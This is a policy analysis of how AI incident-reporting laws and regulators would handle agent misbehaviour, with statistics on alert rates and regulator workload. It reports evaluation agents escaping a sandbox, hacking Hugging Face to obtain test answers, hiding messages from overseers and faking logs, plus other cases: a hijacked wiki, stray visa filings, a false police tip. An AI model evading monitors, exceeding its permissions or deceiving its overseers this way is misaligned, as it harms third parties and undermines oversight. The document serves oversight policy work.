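According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. For the test, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. The models' sandbox had one outside connection, a service that fetched software libraries. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

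California did not require a report of the hack. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been injured, and nobody has suggested that the damage approached $1 billion. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

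The clause on deception is less clear-cut. In KQED's reading, the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Kodama and Chen describe a narrower exclusion, which covers only evaluations designed to elicit deceptive behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in late August that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Snow gave his opinion more than two weeks before that evidence came out.

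Faking logs looks like an attempt to deceive whoever reads them, but the statute also requires that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The office could reasonably doubt that unauthorized access to a test's answer key demonstrated such a risk, and its conclusion may well be right. Still, the treatment of such an event should not have depended on a fine point about an evaluation's purpose.

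GovAI writes that OpenAI did notify the authorities in Europe. The breach fits the Code's five-day tier for serious cybersecurity breaches much better than any of the Act's four outcomes, though one could argue that it meets one of them, serious harm to property. The five days would have started only once OpenAI knew that its models were involved, which was after Hugging Face had dealt with the attack on its own. If OpenAI had been running the newer monitors that it later tried on the recorded activity, the five days could have started within about an hour of the escape, as soon as someone confirmed the alert.

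OpenAI has also reported an event that probably fell below the European threshold. Some of its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, can't fit this into any of the Act's four outcomes, yet the European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a serious incident report. Hennis suggests that a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad just after OpenAI had publicly admitted it needed to disclose more. The Code may have made filing easier, because its signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Commission has not said when the report arrived or which article it came under, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met a deadline.

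Under the federal definitions, the Hugging Face breach was a control incident at OpenAI and a cyber incident at Hugging Face. OpenAI would have been asked to share the details voluntarily under the federal practices, but the agencies published them three months too late to apply. New York's law was not in force either. If it had been, it probably would not have covered the breach, for the same reasons as California's, though its reporting deadline is shorter.

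### The visa applications and the false tip

Anthropic's test model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, but nobody was hurt. Hoefer reports that the State Department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The episode therefore produced none of the AI Act's four outcomes. It also falls outside SB 53, because it caused no injury, and using a live form when the practice one fails to load is not deception. Only the federal definition plainly fits, because the model left the practice environment it was supposed to stay in. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could still argue that incomplete forms were not "significant" actions.

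A harm-based tier has a drawback in a case like this. If Anthropic had noticed and reported the May applications at the time, somebody might have prevented the ones in August.

Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The federal definition covers this because the agencies list an unauthorised message to an outside party as an example of a control incident. The harm-based laws cover it only if the tip led to something much worse than wasted police time. It could have, since a false accusation of murder might send armed officers to an innocent person's door. Even then, SB 53's 24-hour rule would apply only if the event already counted as a critical safety incident.

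Even if every law had covered the tip, Philadelphia would have waited more than two months to receive it. TechRadar reports that the model sent the tip on July 18 and that it went undetected for 72 days, which puts the discovery on about September 28. Anthropic would then have had to file by September 29 under a 24-hour deadline, by October 1 under New York's 72-hour deadline, and by October 13 under California's 15-day deadline. The total delay would have been 73 days under the fastest deadline and 87 under the slowest. Anthropic actually told the police in early October, and they criticised the delay.

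This is why it matters when the clock starts. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 gives the deadline as 15 days from the incident, which would have been August 2 in the Philadelphia case, but the statute counts from discovery. Counting from the incident could put a developer in breach before it knew that anything had happened. However, counting from discovery gives a developer with poor monitoring more time than one with good monitoring, and a developer that never looks for incidents has no deadline.

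Anthropic was not unusually slow. TechRadar reports that 84 days passed between OpenAI's intrusion in Australia and its notice to the government, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach involving its Gemini model. In cases like these, a duty to look for incidents would help more than a shorter deadline.

OpenAI has proposed something similar. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request that SB 53 require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach closely fits that description, but the visa applications and the false tip compromised nobody's confidential information, so a developer could comply with the amended law and still miss both.

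### How nuclear plants report

American nuclear plants have hours to report an incident, while AI developers have days. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2025 rules, a power plant that declared an emergency had to notify the commission within one hour. It had four hours to report an unplanned trip of its protection system while the reactor was running, and eight hours to report a condition that could have prevented a safety system from working. Many of these events also required a written analysis within 60 days.

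These tiers are based on the state of the plant, and none of them requires an injury. The eight-hour tier covers failures of safety systems that turned out not to be needed, so plants must report a kind of near miss. An AI version might give a developer four hours to report that an agent had left its sandbox, and eight to report that a layer of containment had stopped working, whether or not an agent had noticed. The Hugging Face breach would have fallen under the four-hour rule, and the visa applications might have too.

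The nuclear deadlines work because operators usually find out about problems quickly. The United States has fewer than 100 operating power reactors, each with instruments, a known list of safety systems and people in the control room day and night. An AI developer may run thousands of test environments at once and change them weekly, and it learns of trouble from monitors that are often wrong. Copying the four-hour deadline would achieve little in a case like Philadelphia's. The nuclear practice of listing safeguards and requiring reports when they fail transfers better to AI, since a developer can check whether a safeguard works without waiting for an agent to misbehave.

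### An escalation test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues built a framework that combines harm with behaviour, and then tried it on real cases. It helps officials decide whether an AI incident needs an international response, by putting eight questions in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is it within scope, or does an existing rule exclude it, as some do for military systems?
3. Did a model assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights get out, or did the developer lose control of it?
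4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that officials should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Does containing it require countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The three possible results are "escalate", which means that countries need to coordinate, "alert", which means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard", which means that no international response is needed. ("Alert" here is a judgement people make about an incident, not an alert from a monitor.) A yes to question 3 leads straight to "escalate", with no need to show harm. Severe harm that spreads across borders also leads to "escalate". A near miss that reveals a wider weakness leads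 to "alert".

Gomez and colleagues applied these questions to ten documented incidents, asking at each step what officials could have known at the time, and then varied the facts to see when the result changed. The framework classified five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". It worked best on sudden, serious events in which AI plainly played a part. For example, a state-backed group's cyber-espionage campaign using Anthropic's Claude Code triggered immediate escalation.

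Harm that builds up from many small events was harder to classify. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok were producing about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent every hour. One such image might rate 2 or 3 for severity. Question 4 allowed Gomez and colleagues to judge the images as a group, and the result was "escalate". California's law refers to a single incident and has no provision for adding incidents together.

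The Grok result is less certain than it looks. Gomez and colleagues write that the case qualified under the severity question once they had grouped the images, but that it did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm by the numerical descriptions on their scale. Neither did a case about the psychological effects of chatbots. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way of combining those scores. Treating these cases as severe evidently depended partly on judgement, and other assessors might have judged differently.

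The details of one discarded case match the Tumbler Ridge shooting, before which OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with the attacker. The framework removed the case at question 1 because AI had not helped to cause the shooting. That is reasonable for a scheme about harm from AI, but a monitor's warning about a person therefore needs a separate route to the police.

Ten incidents are too few to show how reliable the framework is, and its designers did the scoring themselves. Nearly all ten were notable enough to have entries in a public database of AI incidents. Testing on such prominent cases gives a rough idea of the framework's sensitivity, or how well it catches serious events, but little or no idea of its precision, which depends on how many trivial incidents it would also send to a government.

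The Hugging Face breach would presumably be classed as "escalate" at question 3, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. How the visa applications and the false tip are classed depends on how much disobedience counts as losing control. If any departure from instructions counts, 20 incomplete forms would require international coordination, which seems absurd. If the threshold is higher, both cases would probably reach question 8 and receive an "alert", as did a documented case in which a coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

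Gomez and colleagues also think that existing laws set unhelpful thresholds. A developer cannot easily test whether it has infringed a fundamental right, and a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, though easy to test, excludes nearly all incidents. They point to the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, which use moderate figures such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or 100,000 euros in losses. Similar figures would be easy to write for AI, but an agent's first escape may affect no clients and cause no financial losses, so the rules would also need a tier based on behaviour.

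### Near misses and internal use

GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It argues that the Hugging Face breach provided specific lessons about building safer systems, and that under current rules a similar failure could happen without anyone having to report it or share what they learned.

There is a strong case for covering internal work, because models in training and testing often run with fewer safeguards than released ones. The Hugging Face, visa and Philadelphia episodes all began in a developer's own testing, and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. The European definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which gives a developer an argument for not reporting what an unreleased model does.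 California asks large developers for information about internal use, but the duty quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* is to send summaries of any risk assessments, normally every three months, and a developer could send them on time without mentioning a particular escape.

This extension would not produce many reports. TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions in training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and its author's own tally is over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. Even the higher number comes to only about five a week over those four months. There are surely others that nobody has found or admitted to, but a small office could read several times that many reports.

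Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require developers to report near misses, although aviation investigates them without assigning blame and banks use them to manage risk. The strongest reason for requiring reports of them is that they happen more often than accidents and can reveal a weak safeguard before it fails completely. Hoefer adds that collected reports would show which alarming behaviour in tests rarely leads to harm, which would help a receiving body decide what it can ignore.

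The objection to reporting near misses is that they would swamp the reports that matter. The federal practices tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If every blocked attempt counted, the total would depend mainly on how many agents a company ran and how closely it watched them. A developer with better monitors would look more dangerous than one that had noticed nothing. If there were 100 near misses for each of the five incidents a week, the receiving body would get 500 extra reports a week, most of them describing a safeguard that had worked. Nobody knows the real ratio, and it would change with each new model.

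Developers already have to do some of this work. Hennis points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses, but the Code of Practice mentions them three times. Developers that have signed the Code must consider near misses when they identify risks, and must reassess their safety plans or update their reports on a model if near misses suggest that the risks have grown. They do not have to report each near miss to the AI Office. Requiring this would add less work for the developers than for the office, which would have to read the reports.

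Much of the objection disappears if the law covers only near misses in which a safeguard failed. If an agent tries to get past a safeguard and gives up, the safeguard has worked. Getting through two of three barriers, or through all three without doing any damage, is worth reporting. Under such a rule, the Hugging Face agents would have been reportable as soon as they left their sandbox, before they reached anyone else's computers, though OpenAI could have reported them only once it noticed.

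## Single-event reports and aggregate reports

Severity tiers determine which events need their own report. Most alerts fall below every tier, and a receiving body will learn about them only if the developer reports them in combined form. An aggregate report is a periodic summary that gives counts, rates and categories instead of individual accounts. Two other forms fall between the single-event report and the aggregate report.

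### Four forms of report

Anthropic's 20 stray visa applications, some filed in May 2026 and the rest in August, would look different in each form.

An event report describes a single event and is the quickest form of report, since it can arrive within days or even hours of the developer noticing the event. The paper *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU's Code of Practice that asked developers for the chain of events, as far as they could reconstruct it, and an analysis of the outputs that led to the incident. A report like this in May would have explained how the model came to use the live visa form, which is enough to fix the fault, but it would not have shown whether the fault was common.

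A batch report covers several similar events at once. The EU's rules for financial firms require something close to this. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) counts computer incidents too small to report individually as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms must check for such groups every month. The European Union's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025) then requires them to send the information in aggregated form. The regulator learns that a fault keeps recurring. However, it depends on the firm to group the events correctly, and it can miss an unusual event within the group. The visa applications would probably pass the tests for timing and cause, but the report could not have arrived before the August repeat because until then there was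 nothing to group.

A periodic statistical summary, usually quarterly, gives the number of alerts in each category. The visa applications might appear as 20 events under "unauthorised contact with an outside system", with no mention of visas. The regulator could see which categories were growing but could not investigate any particular event. An event on the first day of a quarter would be three months old before anyone began compiling the figures.

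A rate-triggered report is due when the rate of some event passes a limit. Gomez and colleagues recommend this for "standing conditions", which are harms that continue at a low level across a large population. For example, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If companies had to report whenever such harm existed, they would have to report every week, and the regulator would learn nothing new. Gomez and colleagues would instead require a report when the rate, severity or distribution of the harm changed abnormally, much as banks escalate fraud losses only above a set tolerance. The regulator would not learn from the report why the change had happened. Small changes could also take months to detect, although a large jump would show up within a week.

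### A week with 62 alerts

Suppose a developer's monitor normally raises 40 alerts a week about agents trying passwords that nobody gave them, and one week it raises 62. Staff review all 62 and find that none reaches a reporting tier, so under a system of event reports the regulator receives no report.

If alerts arise independently and at a steady average rate, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The square root of 40 is about 6.3, so the count is

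(62 − 40) ÷ 6.3 ≈ 3.5 standard deviations above the mean.

Chance alone would produce a count of 62 or more about once in 1,300 weeks, or 25 years. A rule requiring a report at three standard deviations would alert the regulator to this week.

But if customers used the agents 50% more that week, the expected number of alerts was 60, with a standard deviation of 7.7, so 62 is unremarkable. Weekly counts can also hide a rise in the rate of alerts. If use fell by a third and the monitor still raised 40 alerts, a chart of weekly counts would be flat, even though 40 is 2.6 standard deviations above the expected number of about 27.

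Adjusting for use does not remove every false signal. A developer that tracks 50 categories should expect a week this extreme by chance about twice a year. Alerts are also often not independent, since one agent stuck in a loop could raise all 22 extra alerts in a minute. Counting sessions that triggered an alert, rather than alerts, would help with such repeats.

Small changes also take time to detect. If the true rate rose by a fifth, to 48 a week, a typical week's count would be only 1.3 standard deviations above the old mean. The developer would need about six weeks of counts before the total was three standard deviations above the total expected at the old rate.

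### The denominator problem

A harm rate is the number of harmful events (the numerator) divided by the number of opportunities for them to occur (the denominator). Santoro (2026) calls the lack of a denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. If reported harms double, AI systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more of the failures, or use may have doubled.

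Public counts of AI incidents are already hard to interpret because there is no agreed measure of AI use to compare them with. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which collects incidents largely from news articles, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%.

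Santoro makes an exception for self-driving cars, where regulators can calculate crashes per million miles. A comparable rate is harder to define in medicine. A hospital could divide injuries by the number of AI outputs, clinician decisions responding to those outputs, or patient encounters in which an AI system was running, and each choice would give a different rate.

AI agents present a similar choice. Suppose the number of sessions stays the same, but the average session grows from 100 actions to 150 and alerts rise from 40 to 62. The rate per session goes up by 55% and the rate per action by 3%. A regulator should use the rate per session to judge whether customers face more risk each time they give an agent a job, and the rate per action to judge whether the model has become more prone to misbehave at each step. Developers who may choose between the rates can report the more flattering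 one, so it would be better to require both.

Even an accurate denominator does not correct for changes to the monitor, such as a lower alarm threshold. A useful summary would therefore give the date of every change to the monitor. A developer that replaces a monitor could also run both versions on the same sample of sessions to show how much of any rise in alerts comes from the replacement.

A low rate can also hide a large number of people. The European Commission's financial rules address this with two limits. An incident meets the test for affected clients if it involves more than 10% of those using a service or more than 100,000 of them. The second limit is aimed mainly at big firms, where 10% could be millions of people. The ChatGPT estimate shows why both limits are needed, since 0.07% looks negligible but amounts to 500,000 people.

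An average severity rating can hide a single grave event. At 40 alerts a week, the developer's quarterly summary would cover 520 alerts. Suppose reviewers rate 519 of them 1 on a five-point severity scale and rate the other 5 because an agent used a stolen password to copy the model's weights to an outside server. The average severity would be 1.008. Publishing the highest rating alongside the average would reveal the event, but possibly three months after the weights were copied.

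### Drug side effects and surgical staplers

Drug regulators receive reports of suspected side effects without a reliable count of how many people took each drug. To get around this, they use disproportionality statistics, which compare reports with other reports. The simplest is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = share of one drug's reports that mention a side effect ÷ share of all other drugs' reports that mention it

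If 30 of 1,000 reports about a drug mention liver damage, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports about other drugs, the ratio is 3% ÷ 1%, or 3. A common rule of thumb is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases and chance is an unlikely explanation.

The same idea would have worked in the password example. If the 40 alerts were normally 10% of a weekly total of 400, and growth in use raised the total to 600, then 62 alerts would be 10.3%. The share correctly stays almost the same, and nobody has to measure use. However, the shares would also stay the same if a new model became worse in every category at once. Comparing developers this way would be harder still, since there are only a few of them and a high ratio might just mean that one company had a better monitor for that kind of event.

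Medical device regulation provides a cautionary example of summary reporting. In the 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began receiving thousands of injury and malfunction reports every month, many of them nearly identical. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* (2019) reports that the agency responded by letting some manufacturers send a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year instead. Larry Kessler, the official who proposed this, wanted reviewers to be able to spot new problems and sudden rises in known ones. Manufacturers still had to report deaths individually. According to Shuren's *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* (2019), the programme, called alternative summary reporting, was meant for well-understood risks, and the FDA granted 108 exemptions under it.

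The spreadsheets went into a database that the public could not see. In 2016 the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who had seen a stapler lock up during an operation searched the public database and found nothing. More than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the programme.

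The FDA ended it in June 2019, three months after that investigation appeared, and released the old reports. Fierce Biotech's *FDA shutters its alternative device report database* puts their number at more than 6 million. It also describes an FDA review of staplers that found over 32,000 malfunctions, over 9,000 serious injuries and 366 deaths, after which the agency proposed moving staplers to a higher risk class.

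The FDA had received the stapler figures for nearly two decades, but KFF Health News reports that the agency began its safety review soon after the story ran. The timing does not prove that publicity caused the review, but it suggests that a regulator can have an alarming total for years without acting on it when no outsider can ask why. For AI, this is a reason to publish at least the totals, even if the details have to stay confidential.

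The programme also distorted the public figures. Under a separate exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits, one pelvic-mesh filing covered as many as 1,175 injuries but counted as a single report. When the summary exemption for surgical staples later ended, a manufacturer's public reports of staple problems rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. Much of that increase presumably came from the change in reporting. FDA's *Exemptions variances and alternate forms adverse event reporting medical devices* explains that the agency has since added fields to its public database that mark summary reports and give the number of events in each.

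AI developers would find it harder than medical device makers to decide which risks are well understood. A surgical stapler may stay on sale for years and fail in the same few ways, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months, and the new one can fail differently. Any permission to report a category of events in aggregate should therefore expire when the model changes.

### Patterns across developers

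Suppose five developers each normally see 40 of the password alerts a week, and then all see 50 in the same week. Each count is only 1.6 standard deviations above that developer's mean, so no developer has reason to report. Together they have 250 alerts where 200 were expected, which is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean and about as unusual as 62 alerts at one developer. The cause might be an attacker trying the same trick on every service, or a flaw in software they all use.

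Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and India but not the United States or China, and in none of them does a receiving body have the job of adding up those figures. Ten had no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents. The other ten had 27 provisions between them that imposed or recommended reporting, and each obligation covered only what the reporting organisation itself controlled. None required anyone to combine reports from different developers or compare their models. Even the EU's rules, which were the most complete, produced a separate view of each company.

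Combining reports requires shared definitions. Gomez and colleagues point out that OpenAI measures risk factors for psychosis and mania, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential" in conversations with its model. These measures overlap, but adding them would be meaningless. Similarly, international banking rules had to standardise loss categories before supervisors could monitor losses across banks.

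The categories also can't be too narrow or too broad. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving agents, warns that very narrow categories can identify the people or companies involved. Publishers of statistics often protect privacy by adding random noise to the counts or suppressing small ones, which would hide a category with only two events. Broad categories avoid these problems but combine events that need different responses.

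*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes tracking which phase each type of incident has reached, much as health agencies track a disease. Detecting a change of phase requires reports in close to real time, so quarterly totals would be too slow. The paper suggests deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest.

Some incidents arise only when several AI systems interact. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the draft guidelines for incident reporting under the EU's AI Act assumed that an incident involves one system and one occurrence. They cite petrol stations in Germany, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without the owners agreeing to raise them. Each algorithm may have been working as intended. If two developers'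 agents interacted in a similar way, neither company's monitor would have an obvious reason to raise an alert, and only someone with both sets of records could see what had happened.

Another of their examples, the state-backed espionage campaign that used Claude, is less convincing. The hackers split the attack into innocent-looking tasks, none of which would have been clearly reportable alone. But the tasks all ran on one company's model, and Anthropic detected the campaign itself. A rule on batches could cover that case without any sharing between developers.

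Sharing between developers would also miss some incidents. A Russian network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda where AI developers would collect it as training data, and an audit found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. Gomez and colleagues write that intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the wider operation, and that developers would not have detected it even with complete sharing. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want users, researchers and whistleblowers to be able to report incidents too, which would bring in some of this outside evidence.

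### Combining the forms

Since each form misses something, an obvious design would require immediate reports for the top tier, regular summaries for everything below it, and raw records whenever the receiving body asks for them. The FDA's replacement programme works much like this. Shuren explains that manufacturers of eligible devices can file public quarterly summaries of malfunctions, but not of deaths or serious injuries, and that the agency can demand individual reports when it needs them.

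Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), recommend a similar division for AI, starting with mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and leaving less serious ones to voluntary reporting, partly to avoid a flood of poor reports. But voluntary reports would make weak statistics. If only two of five developers report their minor events, the receiving body can't calculate an industry rate or tell whether a rise comes from more events or from greater willingness to report them. Automatic counts from monitors would require so little effort that they could be mandatory.

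A mixed design depends on the developer putting each event in the right tier, because a serious event filed as a minor one is reported only as part of a total. The receiving body could check by reading a random sample of the records behind each summary, which works well for common errors but often misses rare ones. If five of the 520 alerts in a quarter were in the wrong tier, a sample of 50 would have only about a 40% chance of including any of them.

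Being able to request raw records is useful only if they still exist. If a developer deletes its logs after 30 days, most of the evidence behind a quarterly summary will be gone before the summary arrives. Some of OpenAI's customers have arranged for the company to keep no data. The law would have to require developers to keep records of flagged sessions for longer than the reporting period, and the receiving body would still need some idea of which records to request.

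Rate triggers can miss a slow deterioration. Suppose a developer compares each week's alerts with the average for the previous quarter, and the true rate rises by 10% every quarter while use stays the same. If the rate starts at 40 alerts a week, the first rise adds four, which is well within normal variation. After three years the rate has more than tripled, but a typical week still doesn't exceed the trigger. Also comparing each week with a fixed baseline year would reveal the trend. But after three years the developer would probably have changed both its models and its monitor, and it could argue that the old figures were no longer comparable.

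## Staff, expertise and queues at the receiving body

The developer in the worked example reviewed its own alerts and still sent the regulator 1,081 reports a day, of which 81 were true. If an analyst at the regulator takes 30 minutes on average to read a report, check it against the accompanying records and decide whether to pursue it, the day's reports take about 540 hours. An analyst has perhaps six productive hours in a working day, so the regulator needs about 90 analysts working every day, including weekends.

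Someone who works 220 days a year covers 60% of the calendar, so keeping 90 desks filled takes about 150 employees. If the regulator wants them busy 80% of the time instead of 100%, it needs about 190. At an assumed $150,000 each for salary and overheads, sorting one developer's reports would cost $28 million a year, not including investigation of the true ones.

The half-hour per report is a guess, and the number of analysts needed scales with it. At five minutes a report, 15 analysts a day would be enough, and at two hours the regulator would need 360. The developer's own review makes a much bigger difference, because without it the regulator would receive about 100,090 alerts a day and need more than 8,300 analysts to read them at half an hour each.

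### Why waits grow before capacity runs out

Ninety analysts could keep up with 540 hours of work only if it arrived evenly. Reports arrive at random times, and an analyst who has nothing to read on a quiet morning can't save that time for a busy afternoon, so queues form even when there are enough staff on average.

The simplest model has one analyst, who takes reports in the order they arrive. Reports arrive independently of one another, and most take less time than the average while a few take much longer. If ρ is the load, meaning the share of the analyst's working time that reports take up, then

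mean wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × mean time per report

| Load | Mean wait, in multiples of the time per report | Mean wait at 30 minutes a report |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 2 hours |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 hours |
| 99% | 99 | 49.5 hours |

Raising the analyst's load from 80% to 95% adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the wait almost five times as long. At 80%, the analyst has a fifth of the day free to catch up after a busy spell, but at 95% only a twentieth. More uniform reports would shorten the wait, which would halve if every report took exactly 30 minutes.

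Reports wait far less with a large team, because each can go to whoever is free. If 24 analysts shared one queue around the clock, the 1,081 daily reports would keep them busy 94% of the time, but the average report would wait only about 14 minutes. With a single analyst who was equally busy, it would wait more than seven hours.

The table is therefore a guide to small offices and scarce specialists. Suppose only one person at the regulator knows enough biology to judge reports about pathogens, and that person can read 12 a day. If an average of 9.6 arrive each day, a report waits about two working hours. If the average rises to 11.4, it waits 9.5 working hours, or more than a day and a half. A regulator with plenty of analysts could still be slow to handle the reports that worry it most.

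### Priorities and surges

Reading urgent reports first greatly shortens their wait and delays other reports much less. For the lone analyst at 95% load, if urgent reports make up a fifth of the work, their average wait falls from 9.5 hours to about 35 minutes, while the wait for everything else rises to just under 12 hours.

The benefit depends on few reports being urgent. If developers learned that marking reports "urgent" got a quick answer, and did so for four-fifths of the work, those reports would wait two hours and the rest about 40 hours. Once the total load passes 100% of capacity, the analyst still gets to the urgent reports quickly, but the backlog in the bottom tier grows without limit, and the analyst may never read a serious report that someone put there by mistake.

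Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated an AI supervisor with the capacity to handle only half its incoming work. Each month it received an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised crowdsourcing and five from experts. When it handled reports in the order they arrived, its backlog grew steadily. After a year at that rate, it would have another year's work waiting.

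Cebrian and colleagues then had the supervisor choose reports by a score that combined potential damage with how easily people could run into the problem. The average potential damage of the reports it handled roughly tripled, from 181 to 559 on the model's scale. A version that also rewarded variety among types of risk reached 458. But when the model assumed that sources report less when the supervisor ignores them, users' reports declined and the problems that mainly users notice, such as poor content moderation, came back.

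The parameters were assumptions chosen to resemble earlier studies of reporting. They assume an expert's report takes about five times as much work as a user's, so experts create more than a third of the workload although they file only 12% of the reports. A larger weakness is that the simulated supervisor knows the damage each report involves and the work it will take as soon as it arrives. A real supervisor has to spend time finding these out, which is most of the job with AI alerts. The tripling is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

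None of these calculations allows for a surge. Suppose a faulty model update sends the regulator 5,000 extra reports within an hour. A team normally at 80% load can read about 270 more reports a day than it usually receives, so it needs 18 or 19 days to clear the extra ones. A team at 95% load can read only 57 more a day and needs almost three months. Spotting early that the extra reports have one cause would save nearly all of this work, but someone has to read enough of them to be sure, and a more serious report about a different problem may be among them.

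### Budgets and headcounts

The receiving bodies are small compared with these numbers, and their published staff figures mostly cover people who evaluate models rather than handle incidents. An evaluator designs a test, runs it over days or weeks and writes up the results. An incident handler has to decide within hours whether something that has already happened needs a response, usually from someone else's incomplete records.

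The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best funded of the government bodies that test advanced models. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. In October the government announced another £120 million for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI's website has put its technical staff at more than 100. Most offers for its technical posts are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, plus a generous pension.

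The AI Security Institute (AISI) is mainly an evaluator. In an April 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister described its role as building an evidence base of risks and informing government decisions. The posts it advertised that summer fit this description. Its *Misuse Red Team* notice sought researchers and engineers to test how people could misuse models. Another notice sought security engineers to protect the institute's own research, not to answer alerts from developers. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, suggested that the technology department start its own incident handling with a pilot database and use the institute for risk assessment.

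The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until recently as CAISI, the centre at NIST that accepts voluntary reports of control incidents. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the year's funding at about $15 million by including part of a loan. It calculates that AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, but gives no headcount for either body.

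CAISI has also been losing people. Transformer reports that the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April 2026. His successor resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also running the centre, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to another outlet's reporting carried in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In a small organisation, three senior people may be most of those able to lead the response to a serious incident.

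A bill before Congress would raise CAISSI's budget to $20 million. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that the centre would need closer to $100 million. The sorting operation in the worked example would cost $28 million, nearly three times the centre's regular budget, and would leave nothing for testing models.

Less is public about the other recipients. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office employed more than 125 people, but they include lawyers, economists and policy staff, and the office also promotes the use of AI. California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's new office do not appear to have published a headcount or budget for AI incidents. The New York office will at least sit in the Department of Financial Services, which has years of experience receiving cyber incident reports that banks and insurers must file within 72 hours.

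There seems to be no published count of AI incident handlers at any of the five, and an evaluation budget is a poor substitute for one. AISI's researchers could probably interpret an unusual incident better than anyone else in government, but handling reports would leave them less time for testing.

### Finding people who can do the work

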